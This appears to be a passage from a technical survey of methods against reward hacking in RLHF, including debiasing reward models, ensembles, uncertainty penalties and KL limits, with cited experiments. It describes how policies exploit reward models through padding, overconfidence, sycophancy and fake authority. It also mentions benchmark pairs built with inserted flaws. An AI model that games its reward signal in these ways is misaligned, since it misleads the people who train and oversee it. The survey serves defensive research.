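Removing a reward model's preference for length can go too far. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school math problems. They paired each wrong answer with either a correct one of similar length or a padded version of that correct answer. Padding raised the average length from 171 to 477 words. An older model favored the padded answers. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove a preference for length, picked the wrong answer more often when the correct one was padded.

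*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) applies the same idea to the network's internal features, which it divides into causes of quality and everything else. It tests this by adding a spurious prefix to the data to imitate flattery. An ordinary reward model's score fell by 11.4 points on familiar data and 5.8 on unfamiliar data, while the divided model's score fell much less.

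A rubric lists the features the reward should depend on. A grader, usually another language model, scores each answer on criteria $c_j$, and the reward is a weighted sum $\sum_j w_jc_j(x,y)$. For a medical question, the rubric might give a weight of 0.6 to the correct dose and 0.4 to naming the main side effects. Padding doesn't directly increase the reward, but a confident tone may still raise the grader's scores, and the reward doesn't encourage the policy to include anything the rubric omits.

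Bounding the score limits how much any feature can add to it. For example, a developer can replace $r$ with $\sigma(r-r_0)$, where $r_0$ is the score of a reference answer. In the length example, the first 100 extra words raise the bounded score from 0.50 to 0.80, but going from 200 to 300 extra words raises it only from 0.94 to 0.98. This weakens the incentive to keep padding. The ranking of answers doesn't change, so best-of-N sampling still picks the same one. Fein and colleagues point out that such a transformation cannot remove one spurious feature and leave the rest of the reward unchanged.

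Averaging the weights of several reward models combines them into one network with little compute. This can cancel quirks of individual models but, like ensembling, it cannot remove a bias toward longer responses that they all share.

### Sparse non-negative factors

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, try to remove spurious features without naming them. An ordinary reward model multiplies a long list of internal features by positive and negative weights. Their model, BNRM, uses factors that can only add to the score:

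$$r(x,y)=\sum_k\theta_k(x,y)\,\Phi_k,\qquad \theta_k\ge0,\quad \Phi_k\ge0.$$

Here $\theta_k$ measures how strongly factor $k$ is present in a response, and $\Phi_k$ is that factor's weight, which is the same for all responses. Suppose a response has an accuracy factor of 2 and a length factor of 3. With weights of 1 and 0.5, it scores 3.5. If training reduces the length weight to zero, it scores 2, however long it is.

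The network predicts a probability distribution $q$ for each factor and weight instead of a single number. Training maximizes

$$\mathbb E_q\big[\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))\big]-\eta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big)-\eta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\Phi)\,\|\,p(\Phi)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. The first term rewards fitting the comparisons. The KL terms pull $q$ toward prior distributions $p$ that encourage sparsity, meaning that most factors stay close to zero, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the pull.

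This objective does not identify length as the wrong feature. If length predicted the choices well enough, a sparse model could keep length as a feature and drop accuracy. The argument for BNRM therefore depends on its test results.

Duan and colleagues trained a small language model, Gemma 2B, on 40,000 comparisons. BNRM raised accuracy on held-out data from the same source to 74.2 percent, from 68.8 percent with the ordinary method. On three datasets from other sources, it raised accuracy from 70.3 to 83.6 percent, from 69.1 to 75.2 percent, and from 64.5 to 72.5 percent. With a newer base model, accuracy rose by about 3 to 4 points on all four test sets.

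They also used a hard test in which the rejected answers are longer and better formatted than the preferred ones. The correlation between length and score fell from 0.488 to 0.123, although training included no explicit instruction to ignore length. But accuracy on the full benchmark, which includes this test, rose only from 57.3 to 60.4 percent, so a model can largely stop rewarding length and still misjudge many answers.

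The results of policy training are mixed. Duan and colleagues optimized two language models against a BNRM reward and tested them on eight benchmarks. The average of the listed scores rose from 67.5 to 75.0 percent for the first model, with nearly all of the gain coming from a trivia test and a reading test. For the second model, the average rose from 62.1 to 62.3 percent, and four of the five alternative methods did better. The paper reports lower averages for both starting models than its listed scores imply. Two experts also compared 50 pairs of answers from the first model before and after training, and preferred the new answer 51 percent of the time and the old one 31 percent. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that an ordinary reward model would have done worse.

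### Editing the output layer

Retraining a reward model for every new shortcut is expensive. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) instead edits the last layer of a trained model. This layer computes the score as $r=w^\top h$, where $h$ is the network's internal description of the prompt and response and $w$ is a vector of weights.

The edit starts from pairs of a good answer and a "hacked" one that contains a known flaw. For each type of flaw $k$, HARVE selects the set $F_k$ of pairs in which the reward model wrongly prefers the hacked answer, and averages the difference in $h$:

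$$v_k\propto\frac{1}{|F_k|}\sum_{i\in F_k}\big(h_i^{\text{hacked}}-h_i^{\text{good}}\big).$$

It then reduces the part of $w$ that points along these directions:

$$w_{\text{new}}=w-\alpha Pw,$$

where $P$ projects onto the space that the directions $v_k$ span. No other part of the network changes.

Since $Pv_k=v_k$, an edit of strength $\alpha$ multiplies the hacked answers' average advantage on the selected pairs by $1-\alpha$. If that advantage is 2 points, $\alpha=1$ produces a tie and $\alpha=1.25$ puts the hacked answers 0.5 points behind. This explains why the best values for the eight models in the study were all above 1, ranging from 1.10 to 2.50.

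To test the method, Liu and colleagues built RewardHackBench, which has 1,203 matched pairs covering 13 patterns in five groups: fake authority, broken reasoning, sycophancy, off-topic answers, and style over substance. Two New York attorneys drafted or revised the questions and good answers for 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance. GPT-5-mini then inserted one flaw into each answer while keeping its length and structure, and three law students reviewed the results. The hacked answers were 1 percent longer on average, so a reward model could not identify them by length. The other 419 pairs came from an existing benchmark.

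The eight reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, preferred the good answer in 67.5 to 84.1 percent of test pairs. Some patterns were much harder. When the bad answer had necessary caveats removed, one model chose the good answer only 21.4 percent of the time. The largest model did worse overall than models with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

For each model, Liu and colleagues edited out three or four of its worst legal and professional patterns. On new examples of these patterns, the eight models' average preference for the good answer rose from 62.3 to 86.2 percent. The better of two fine-tuning methods reached 69.6 percent with the same examples. These averages come from the individual models' results; the gain stated in the paper's text is somewhat smaller.

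Fein and colleagues removed directions from $h$ instead of $w$, which has the same effect on the score when the output layer is linear. Their edit reduced biases related to length, expressions of uncertainty and the order of answers. It worked poorly for sycophancy and for preferences for particular language models' writing styles, which a single direction doesn't capture well. HARVE improved on its sycophancy patterns, perhaps because it removes several directions at once and derives them from the model's mistakes.

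### Reweighting old comparisons

None of these methods directly addresses the fact that the policy's responses keep changing. Off-policy corrected reward modeling, the method of Ackermann and colleagues, reweights the old comparisons toward the current policy's responses, much as weighted conformal prediction reweights old errors, and retrains the reward model on them. If $\pi_1$ is the starting policy and $\pi_i$ the current one, each comparison gets the weight

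$$\omega=\frac{\pi_i(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l\mid x)}.$$

If both responses in a pair are twice as likely under the current policy as before, the pair gets a weight of 4, and if both are half as likely, it gets 0.25. With unlimited data, this weighting makes the old comparisons equivalent to new ones from the current policy.

With limited data, the weights soon become unstable, because a response's probability is a product over all its tokens (the word pieces a language model generates). If each token in two 100-token responses becomes 5 percent more likely, the weight is $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000. If each becomes 5 percent less likely, the weight is about 0.00004. A few comparisons can then determine the whole reward model. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound with a term proportional to $W/\sqrt N$, where $W$ is the largest weight and $N$ is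 the number of comparisons. If $W$ grows tenfold, keeping this term constant takes a hundred times as much data.

They therefore raise the weights to the power 0.001, so a weight of 17,000 becomes 1.01. This makes training stable but removes most of the correction. In summarization experiments judged by a larger reward model instead of humans, the full method still raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9 to 73.6 percent. Gains on chat data were about 3 points.

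The reweighting may not be the main cause of this improvement. The method also moves the reference point of the KL penalty to the latest policy each time it retrains the reward model. In a single-seed comparison, the win rate was 59.6 percent with ordinary training and 67.5 percent when only the reference point was moved. Adding the reweighted reward model raised it to 68.6 percent after one retraining and 71.7 percent after two.

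Other methods also avoid new labels. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts the reward model's training to the policy's new, unlabeled responses. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) leaves the reward model unchanged and gives less weight to responses whose scores are fragile.

### Collecting new comparisons in rounds

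If no annotator ever saw an emoji-filled answer, there are no existing comparisons of such answers to reweight. New comparisons can provide the missing data, but they require more labeling.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this over four rounds. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts, and a large reward model simulated the human choices. The researchers then trained a new, much smaller reward model and optimized a policy against it. The gap between the learned reward and the simulated true reward narrowed with each round. In the first round, the simulated true reward collapsed once the policy moved far from its starting point, but by the fourth round it did not fall as low. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

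Training on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. When these were sampled down to the size of one round's data, they did only slightly better than the newest data alone, so much of the benefit probably came from having more data. Averaging the weights of the reward models from different rounds gave no clear gain over using the latest one.

Restarting each round from the original policy also worked best. When training continued from the previous policy, it often failed to recover from earlier overoptimization. Ackermann and colleagues continued from the previous policy and still saw improvement, but their KL penalty was hundreds of times as strong, which probably limited overoptimization at each stage.

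### Shortcuts that nobody listed

*DynaCF* (2026) raises the main objection to much of this work, which is that many methods correct only shortcuts that someone has already identified. For example, *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects for length, number of paragraphs, word overlap, exclamation marks and bold text. A policy trained against the corrected model could still exploit a shortcut that isn't on that list.

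Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They optimized a small language model against a leading reward model and subtracted a penalty for length. The answers became shorter, as intended, but also overconfident, and accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. Because it reduced the reward for longer answers, sounding certain became an easier way to score well.

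HARVE allows a more direct test because the edits never used examples from the off-topic and style groups. The averages below are across the eight models.

| Test | Good answer preferred before | After | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns used for the edit | 62.3% | 86.2% | 8 of 8 |
| Off-topic answers, never used | 66.8% | 72.5% | 6 of 8 |
| Style over substance, never used | 79.8% | 78.7% | 3 of 8 |

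The correction partly carried over to off-topic answers, but on average it did not carry over to polished answers with flawed content. The average score on a separate benchmark of chat, code, math and safety questions rose from 56.4 to 61.7 percent, though Liu and colleagues had considered that benchmark when choosing $\alpha$. They did not train a policy against the edited models, so it is unknown which shortcuts a policy would then learn.

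Automatic searches can add to the list. *UNMASK* (2026) searched a preference benchmark for surface features that predict the labels. It found length, formatting and the wording of apologetic refusals, none of which had been specified in advance. None of its 95 candidate features passed on the questions about following precise instructions. There may have been no shortcut in those questions, or the search may have been unable to express it.

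A developer also cannot confirm that a repair worked by testing the reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that removing a bias, shifting it to another feature and overcorrecting it can all give identical results on such a set, even if the true reward of every answer is known. The difference appears only in what a policy writes after being optimized against the repaired model. They reviewed 30 published repairs, and none was published with enough evidence to tell these outcomes apart. They recommend optimizing at least two different starting policies against the repaired model and measuring changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness.

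## Lowering rewards where the reward model is uncertain

Developers cannot list every shortcut in advance, but many shortcuts lead a policy to write answers unlike those in the training data. A more general defense is to lower the reward wherever the reward model is likely to be wrong, much as a penalty on uncertain rollouts restrains a robot's planner.

A single score does not show how uncertain the reward model is. Suppose two answers score 2 and 1, which predicts that 73 percent of people prefer the first. If each score could be off by 0.1, the true share is between 69 and 77 percent. If each could be off by 1, it is anywhere between 27 and 95 percent, so optimizing for the higher score could favor the answer that most people like less.

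### Where the uncertainty estimate comes from

The most common uncertainty estimate comes from an ensemble of reward models trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds. Combining their scores raises a problem that world models do not have, because comparisons determine only the differences between scores. One member may score every answer to a prompt 100 points higher than another does, which would make taking the lowest or median score meaningless. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, solve this by adding a small training penalty on the squared sum of each pair's two scores, which centers every member's scores near zero.

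A cheaper estimate needs only one reward model. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use its last-layer features $e(x,y)$, the list of numbers from which the output layer computes the score. Their estimate is

$$u(x,y)=c\,\sqrt{e(x,y)^\top M^{-1}e(x,y)},\qquad M=\lambda I+\sum_i e_ie_i^\top,$$

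where the sum runs over the answers in the training data, $I$ is the identity matrix, $\lambda$ is a small constant and $c$ sets the scale. Suppose there are two features, $\lambda$ is 1, and all 99 training answers have the features (1, 0). Then $M$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. A new answer with features (1, 0) has an uncertainty of $0.1c$, and one with features (0, 1) has an uncertainty of $c$, ten times as much.

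This method takes little computation, but the underlying theorem assumes an infinitely wide network. The method also measures uncertainty only in the output layer and assumes the features are reliable. If the network gives a bad answer the same features as ordinary good ones, the estimated uncertainty will be low. The method also needs the reward model's training data, which a developer using someone else's model may not have.

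A reward model can also output a distribution instead of a single score. Models that predict a mean and a variance mostly learn aleatoric uncertainty, such as disagreement among people about a joke. Penalizing that variance would steer the assistant away from matters of taste, even where data are plentiful. The model of Duan and colleagues represents both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Its random factors for each response capture ambiguity in the preferences, and its random weights capture uncertainty about how much each factor counts. The Laplace approximation is another option, and *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) cites earlier work that used it to reduce overoptimization in best-of-N sampling.

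The choice among these methods may matter less than the model they are applied to. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared several ensemble and Bayesian methods and found that the model's size and starting weights had the largest effect. Most earlier studies started from a general language model, and the paper suggests that many would have done better starting from a model already tuned to score answers. *RewardUQ* measured accuracy and calibration on labeled comparisons, which is an easier test than optimizing a policy against the scores.

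### What ensembles catch and what they miss

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of ensembles as a defense against overoptimization in RLHF. Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human annotators to label pairs of answers, then trained five smaller reward models on those labels. They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score (the worst-case rule), or the average minus a multiple of the variance. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators.

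In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, ensembles raised the final true score over single reward models by about 30 percent with clean labels and about 75 percent with flipped ones. The worst-case and variance rules showed no overoptimization, but averaging did when labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the worst-case and variance rules needed a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 to prevent overoptimization. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance.

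Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and reached a less favorable conclusion. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times to get 25 reward models. For summaries, the largest models were all about 71 percent accurate on familiar comparisons. But when two of them each picked the best of 64 new summaries, they chose the same one 43 percent of the time if they shared pretraining and 26 percent if they did not. Models that shared pretraining also tended to overrate the same summaries.

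A larger reward model then compared the chosen summaries with those of the starting policy. Summaries chosen by a single reward model won 85.3 percent of these comparisons, compared with 87.3 percent for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90.0 percent for one with separate pretraining. The plain average generally did about as well as the conservative rules.

Ensemble members that were pretrained separately still shared some errors. In the dialogue data, about 8 percent of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. The same shift occurred in policies trained against three of the five members individually. In a summarization task, the policy trained against the ensemble wrote summaries twice as long as before. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that members differ near the boundary between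 good and bad answers but may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the data.

Later theory puts a number on the loss from shared errors. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express an ensemble of $J$ equally reliable members as an equivalent number of independent ones:

$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.5, five members are worth 1.7 independent ones, and no number of members is worth more than two. Adding seeds therefore soon stops helping, and a developer gains more from members with different pretraining.

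### One formula behind three rules

Coste and colleagues treated the average, the worst case and the variance penalty as separate rules. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one principle. Let $p$ be the distribution of rewards that the developer considers plausible for a response. An imaginary adversary may replace $p$ with a worse distribution $Q$, at a cost of $b$ times the KL divergence between them. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

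$$\tilde r=\min_Q\big\{\mathbb E_Q[r]+b\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\}.$$

To find the minimum, define a version of $p$ that puts more weight on low rewards:

$$Q^*(r)=\frac{p(r)\,e^{-r/b}}{C},\qquad C=\mathbb E_p\big[e^{-r/b}\big].$$

Writing $p$ in terms of $Q^*$ turns the total into

$$\mathbb E_Q[r]+b\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)=b\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*)-b\log C.$$

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The adversary's best choice is therefore $Q=Q^*$, which leaves

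$$\tilde r=-b\log\mathbb E_p\big[e^{-r/b}\big].$$

Suppose a response is equally likely to deserve a score of 5 or −1, so the score has an average of 2 and a variance of 9. A response that certainly deserves 1 has an effective reward of 1 for every $b$.

| b | Effective reward of the uncertain response | Average minus variance/(2b) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| 10 | 1.56 | 1.55 |
| 1 | −0.31 | −2.5 |
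| 0.1 | −0.93 | −43 |

At $b=10$ the uncertain response still beats the steady one, and at $b=1$ it loses. The order changes at about 4.2.

As $b$ grows, changing the distribution becomes too expensive for the adversary, and the effective reward approaches the average. As $b$ approaches zero, changes become free, and the effective reward approaches the worst score, −1. Between these limits, the formula expands into

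$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2b}+\dots,$$

where $\mu$ is the average and $\sigma^2$ the variance. Dropping the remaining terms gives the variance rule, which is exact if the rewards follow a normal distribution. With only two possible scores it is badly off when $b$ is small. At $b=1$ it gives −2.5, although the response cannot deserve less than −1.

Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles. With five members, the estimated variance already has a typical error of 71 percent, and the later terms are harder to estimate. Judging from the table, their advice seems sound only when the members' spread is small compared with $b$.

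Hahami and colleagues also propose setting $b$ equal to the weight of the KL penalty by default, so that the developer does not have to tune the variance coefficient, though they note that $b$ and the KL weight could differ. Coste and colleagues used a KL weight of 0.01, which would make the coefficient 50, a hundred times the value that worked best in their best-of-N tests. Hahami and colleagues ran no training experiments, so it is unclear whether their default is usable.

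The formula is also pessimistic by choice. A derivation from Bayesian inference gives the same expression without the two minus signs, which raises uncertain rewards. The uncertain response's reward would then be 4.31 at $b=1$. This optimism is unsuitable for a policy that learns from a fixed model, as it is for a robot's planner.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) penalizes answers that look unfamiliar to the reward model. Its method, caution, reverses an exploration technique that rewards an agent for reaching states a network predicts badly.

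Caution freezes the reward model and trains a smaller network to predict the internal features at one of the reward model's layers from the prompt and the answer. The smaller network trains on the language model's own answers to the training questions in GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and needs no labels. Its squared prediction error should be small for typical answers and large for unusual ones. Yu and colleagues put this error and the reward on a common scale, then pick the answer with the best combination of high reward and low error.

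They tested the method with answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on GSM8K, MATH-500 (harder math problems) and BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning tasks). They trained the predictor only on GSM8K. The table shows accuracy when choosing among 512 answers, with the best accuracy at any sample size in parentheses.

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model and penalty | Penalty alone |
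|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% (79.3%) | 81.1% (82.6%) | 80.3% (81.3%) |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% (11.5%) | 10.1% (12.3%) | 11.9% (13.6%) |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% (17.3%) | 11.0% (18.5%) | 22.1% (22.9%) |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the damage from searching over many answers. The choice of features mattered, because a predictor trained on the outputs of a random network reached at most 74.9 percent accuracy with 512 answers. A developer cannot choose the predictor by its prediction error, because larger predictors roughly halved that error but ended at 78.4 to 80.2 percent accuracy, compared with 81.3 to 82.2 percent for the small ones. Yu and colleagues explain that the larger predictors also learned to reconstruct unfamiliar answers.

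On BigBench-Hard, choosing answers with the reward model was less accurate than not selecting. The tests included samples of one answer, which involve no selection, and these were right at most about 17 percent of the time. The answer the reward model scored highest among 512 was right only 1.7 percent of the time. Giving the reward model's scores any weight lowered accuracy, so the penalty alone did best because it ignored them. A developer entering a new domain without labeled answers would not know to ignore the scores.

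This result shows that typical answers can be better than those a bad reward model selects, but it does not show that the penalty measures the reward model's error. Typicality is also unusually helpful on these tests, where each question has one right answer, whereas the most typical poem or research idea is rarely the best one. On one GSM8K question, the answer that the reward model ranked first among 1,000 was long, wrong and not in the requested format, and the combined score moved it to 996th place. On another question, the combined score raised a short, correct, properly formatted answer from 976th place to first. Some of the gain may therefore come from favoring answers in the requested format.

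### Asking whether an update could change direction

Reinforcement learning often samples a group of answers to each prompt and computes each answer's advantage, which is its score minus the group's average. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Ono and colleagues argue that reward hacking often comes from errors that flip the advantage's sign. Their method, SignCert-PO (April 2026), calculates how much the reward model's output layer would have to change to flip it.

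Let $h_j$ be the features of answer $j$, $\bar h$ the group's average features and $w$ the weights of the output layer. The advantage is $A_j=w^\top(h_j-\bar h)$. A change of length $\epsilon$ in $w$ can alter the advantage by at most $\epsilon\|h_j-\bar h\|$, so the smallest change that can flip its sign has length

$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j-\bar h\|}.$$

SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by $1-\epsilon/\Delta_j$. Suppose two answers both score 1 point above average, but their features lie at distances of 2 and 10 from the group's average, giving $\Delta$ values of 0.5 and 0.1. With $\epsilon=0.2$, the first advantage shrinks to 0.6 and the second becomes −1, so training makes the second answer less likely. The developer sets $\epsilon$ by choosing the share of answers whose updates will be reversed, which was 40 percent in one series of tests.

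The method also reduces how strongly training discourages answers with below-average scores. If the reward model underrates a good but unusual answer, training therefore discourages that answer less than it would if a penalty were subtracted from its score.

Ono and colleagues compared SignCert-PO with other methods on summaries and on general instructions. A larger reward model judged how often each policy's answer beat a reference answer written by a person:

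| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 15.7% | 27.3% | 37.8% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 21.0% | 66.9% | 26.9% |
| Variance rule, three reward models | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.3% |
| Last-layer uncertainty | 47.0% | 58.1% | 36.0% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 48.6% |

Across six settings, three of them with larger models, SignCert-PO did best in five. The exception was summaries with Qwen2.5 1.5B, where a method that changes how the reward model is trained did best, at 78.3 percent. The variance rule did poorly, unlike in the experiments of Coste and colleagues, but this ensemble had only three members, each smaller than the single reward model to keep the total size similar.

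Zhang and colleagues' last-layer method is to look for the one output layer within the range of uncertainty that is worst for the policy as a whole. This is less pessimistic than penalizing each answer separately, since no single layer is the worst for every answer. Ono and colleagues object that the resulting correction pushes all answers in the same direction, whether or not their scores are reliable.

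SignCert-PO adds almost no computing time and needs neither extra reward models nor the old training data. It helped most when the reward model had learned from few comparisons. But it did not replace the KL penalty, since true quality collapsed with or without SignCert-PO when the KL weight was 0.001. Ono and colleagues also used the judge's win rates to choose every method's settings, which requires a better judge than the reward model being optimized.

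### Confident errors and good surprises

All these methods rely on uncertainty being high where errors are large. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) formally assumes that the expected error is at most some increasing function of the uncertainty. This assumption fails when reward models confidently make the same error.

Suppose five reward models have all learned to give a padded answer 4.16 extra points, as in the earlier example of length. Because they agree completely, the formula of Hahami and colleagues subtracts nothing, whatever the value of $b$. The last-layer estimate is low if long answers were common in the training data, and caution's penalty is low if the language model often pads its answers. In SignCert-PO, padding doesn't affect the comparison with the group's average once every answer in the group is equally padded.

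Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the scores alone can correct an error that all the reward models share. If every model overrates padded answers by 2 points, their scores, and therefore their disagreement, are the same as they would be if padding really made answers 2 points better.

The opposite mistake is to penalize a good answer because it is new. The response that half of an ensemble scores at 5 and the other half at −1 could be an exploit that the first half overrates, or an excellent answer that the second half underrates. At $b=1$ its reward is −0.31 in both cases, which is lower than the dull answer's reward of 1. The policy then rarely writes such answers, so they will also be rare in any comparisons that people label later.

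Detecting errors shared by all the reward models requires outside evidence of quality, such as human ratings or a program that checks answers. Afrin and Shihab show that random noise in a single outside measure can't be distinguished from a shared error. They recommend using two outside measures whose errors are independent, for example an exact checker and a separate judge. The developer can then calculate how the reward models' apparent errors under one measure vary with those under the other, and the noise cancels on average.

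## Limiting how far a policy departs from its reference

When several reward models share an error, comparing their scores doesn't reveal it. Even without knowing where the reward model is wrong, a developer can limit the damage by keeping the optimized policy close to its reference policy, whose responses resemble those in the human comparisons used to train the reward model. However, the usual measure of distance between policies can be very small for some dangerous changes.

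### The KL penalty and its solution

RLHF normally measures the distance by the KL divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

averaged over prompts. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Training then maximizes

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $b$ is the weight of the penalty. To find the best policy, reweight the reference policy by the exponential of the reward:

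$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/b}}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/b}\big].$$

Writing $r$ in terms of $\pi^*$ turns the objective into $b\log Z-b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The second term is zero when $\pi=\pi^*$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective.

Suppose the reference policy gives a certain response 1 percent of the time, and that response scores 3 points higher than every other response. The optimized policy gives it 17 percent of the time with $b=1$ and 80 percent of the time with $b=0.5$.

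Best-of-N has no penalty weight, but $N$ limits the distance. Take a response that outscores a share $u$ of the reference policy's responses. Best-of-N makes it $Nu^{N-1}$ times as likely as before, if no two responses tie. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the selected responses gives

$$\mathrm{KL}=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

This is about 0.64 nats for $N=4$ and 5.24 nats for $N=512$. Ties can only lower this value, so the formula is an upper bound in general.

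### How true quality rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of how true quality changes with this distance. A reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced human annotators and defined the true, or "gold," reward. Its labels trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and Gao and colleagues optimized policies against those. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gold reward followed

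$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method.

Both curves rise and then fall. By the first formula, best-of-N peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and loses its entire gain at twice that $d$, which is four times the KL divergence. By the second, reinforcement learning loses its entire gain at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

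Larger reward models allowed more optimization before the true reward began to fall. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence from the reference, so the larger policy did not overoptimize noticeably sooner. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so a safe KL budget for one method may be wrong for the other.

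The same curve appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning formula also fits the win rates, as judged by GPT-4, of methods that train the policy directly on human comparisons.

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curves depend on the amount of comparison data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the true rewards of different responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. For any policy with a KL budget of $K$ that learns from $M$ comparisons, the gain in average true reward is at most

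$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The first limit arises because raising the mean of a normal distribution by $m$ requires a KL divergence of at least $m^2/2\sigma^2$ nats. For example, choosing the best of 100 responses has a divergence of 3.6 nats, which allows a gain of at most 2.7 standard deviations. With a perfect scorer, the gain would be about 2.5. The second limit arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and provide no information about the others. A KL budget much larger than $\log(pM)$ therefore adds risk without increasing the possible gain. In practice $p$ is unknown, but the rule still implies that doubling the number of comparisons justifies only about 0.7 nats more.

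To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each trained model, they found the highest gold reward at any sample size up to 8,192. For the smallest model, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2 percent of the variation in this highest reward, $\log M$ explained 99.0 percent, and $M$ itself explained only 57.1 percent.

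This is strong evidence that the benefit of more data slows roughly logarithmically, but weak evidence for the square root. Each prompt had 300 comparisons, so the larger datasets also covered more prompts, and some of the benefit may come from that variety. The smallest dataset covered only two prompts. The experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and policy training to future work.

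### Why the KL penalty can be too weak

Suppose the reference policy gives a certain output once in a billion responses, and a new policy gives it 1 percent of the time but otherwise behaves as before. The KL divergence is

$$0.01\log\frac{0.01}{10^{-9}}+0.99\log 0.99\approx0.15\text{ nats},$$

less than that of picking the better of two responses. If the reward model overrates the output by 1,000 points, the new policy gains 10 points of predicted reward. With $b=1$, the penalty takes back only 0.15. The optimal policy under this penalty would go further and give the output almost every time.

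The chi-squared divergence is much larger for such a change because it averages the probability ratio itself instead of the logarithm:

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\frac12\left(\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]-1\right).$$

| Policy | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Best of 512 | 5.24 | 128 |
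| One-in-a-billion output, given 1% of the time | 0.15 | 50,000 |

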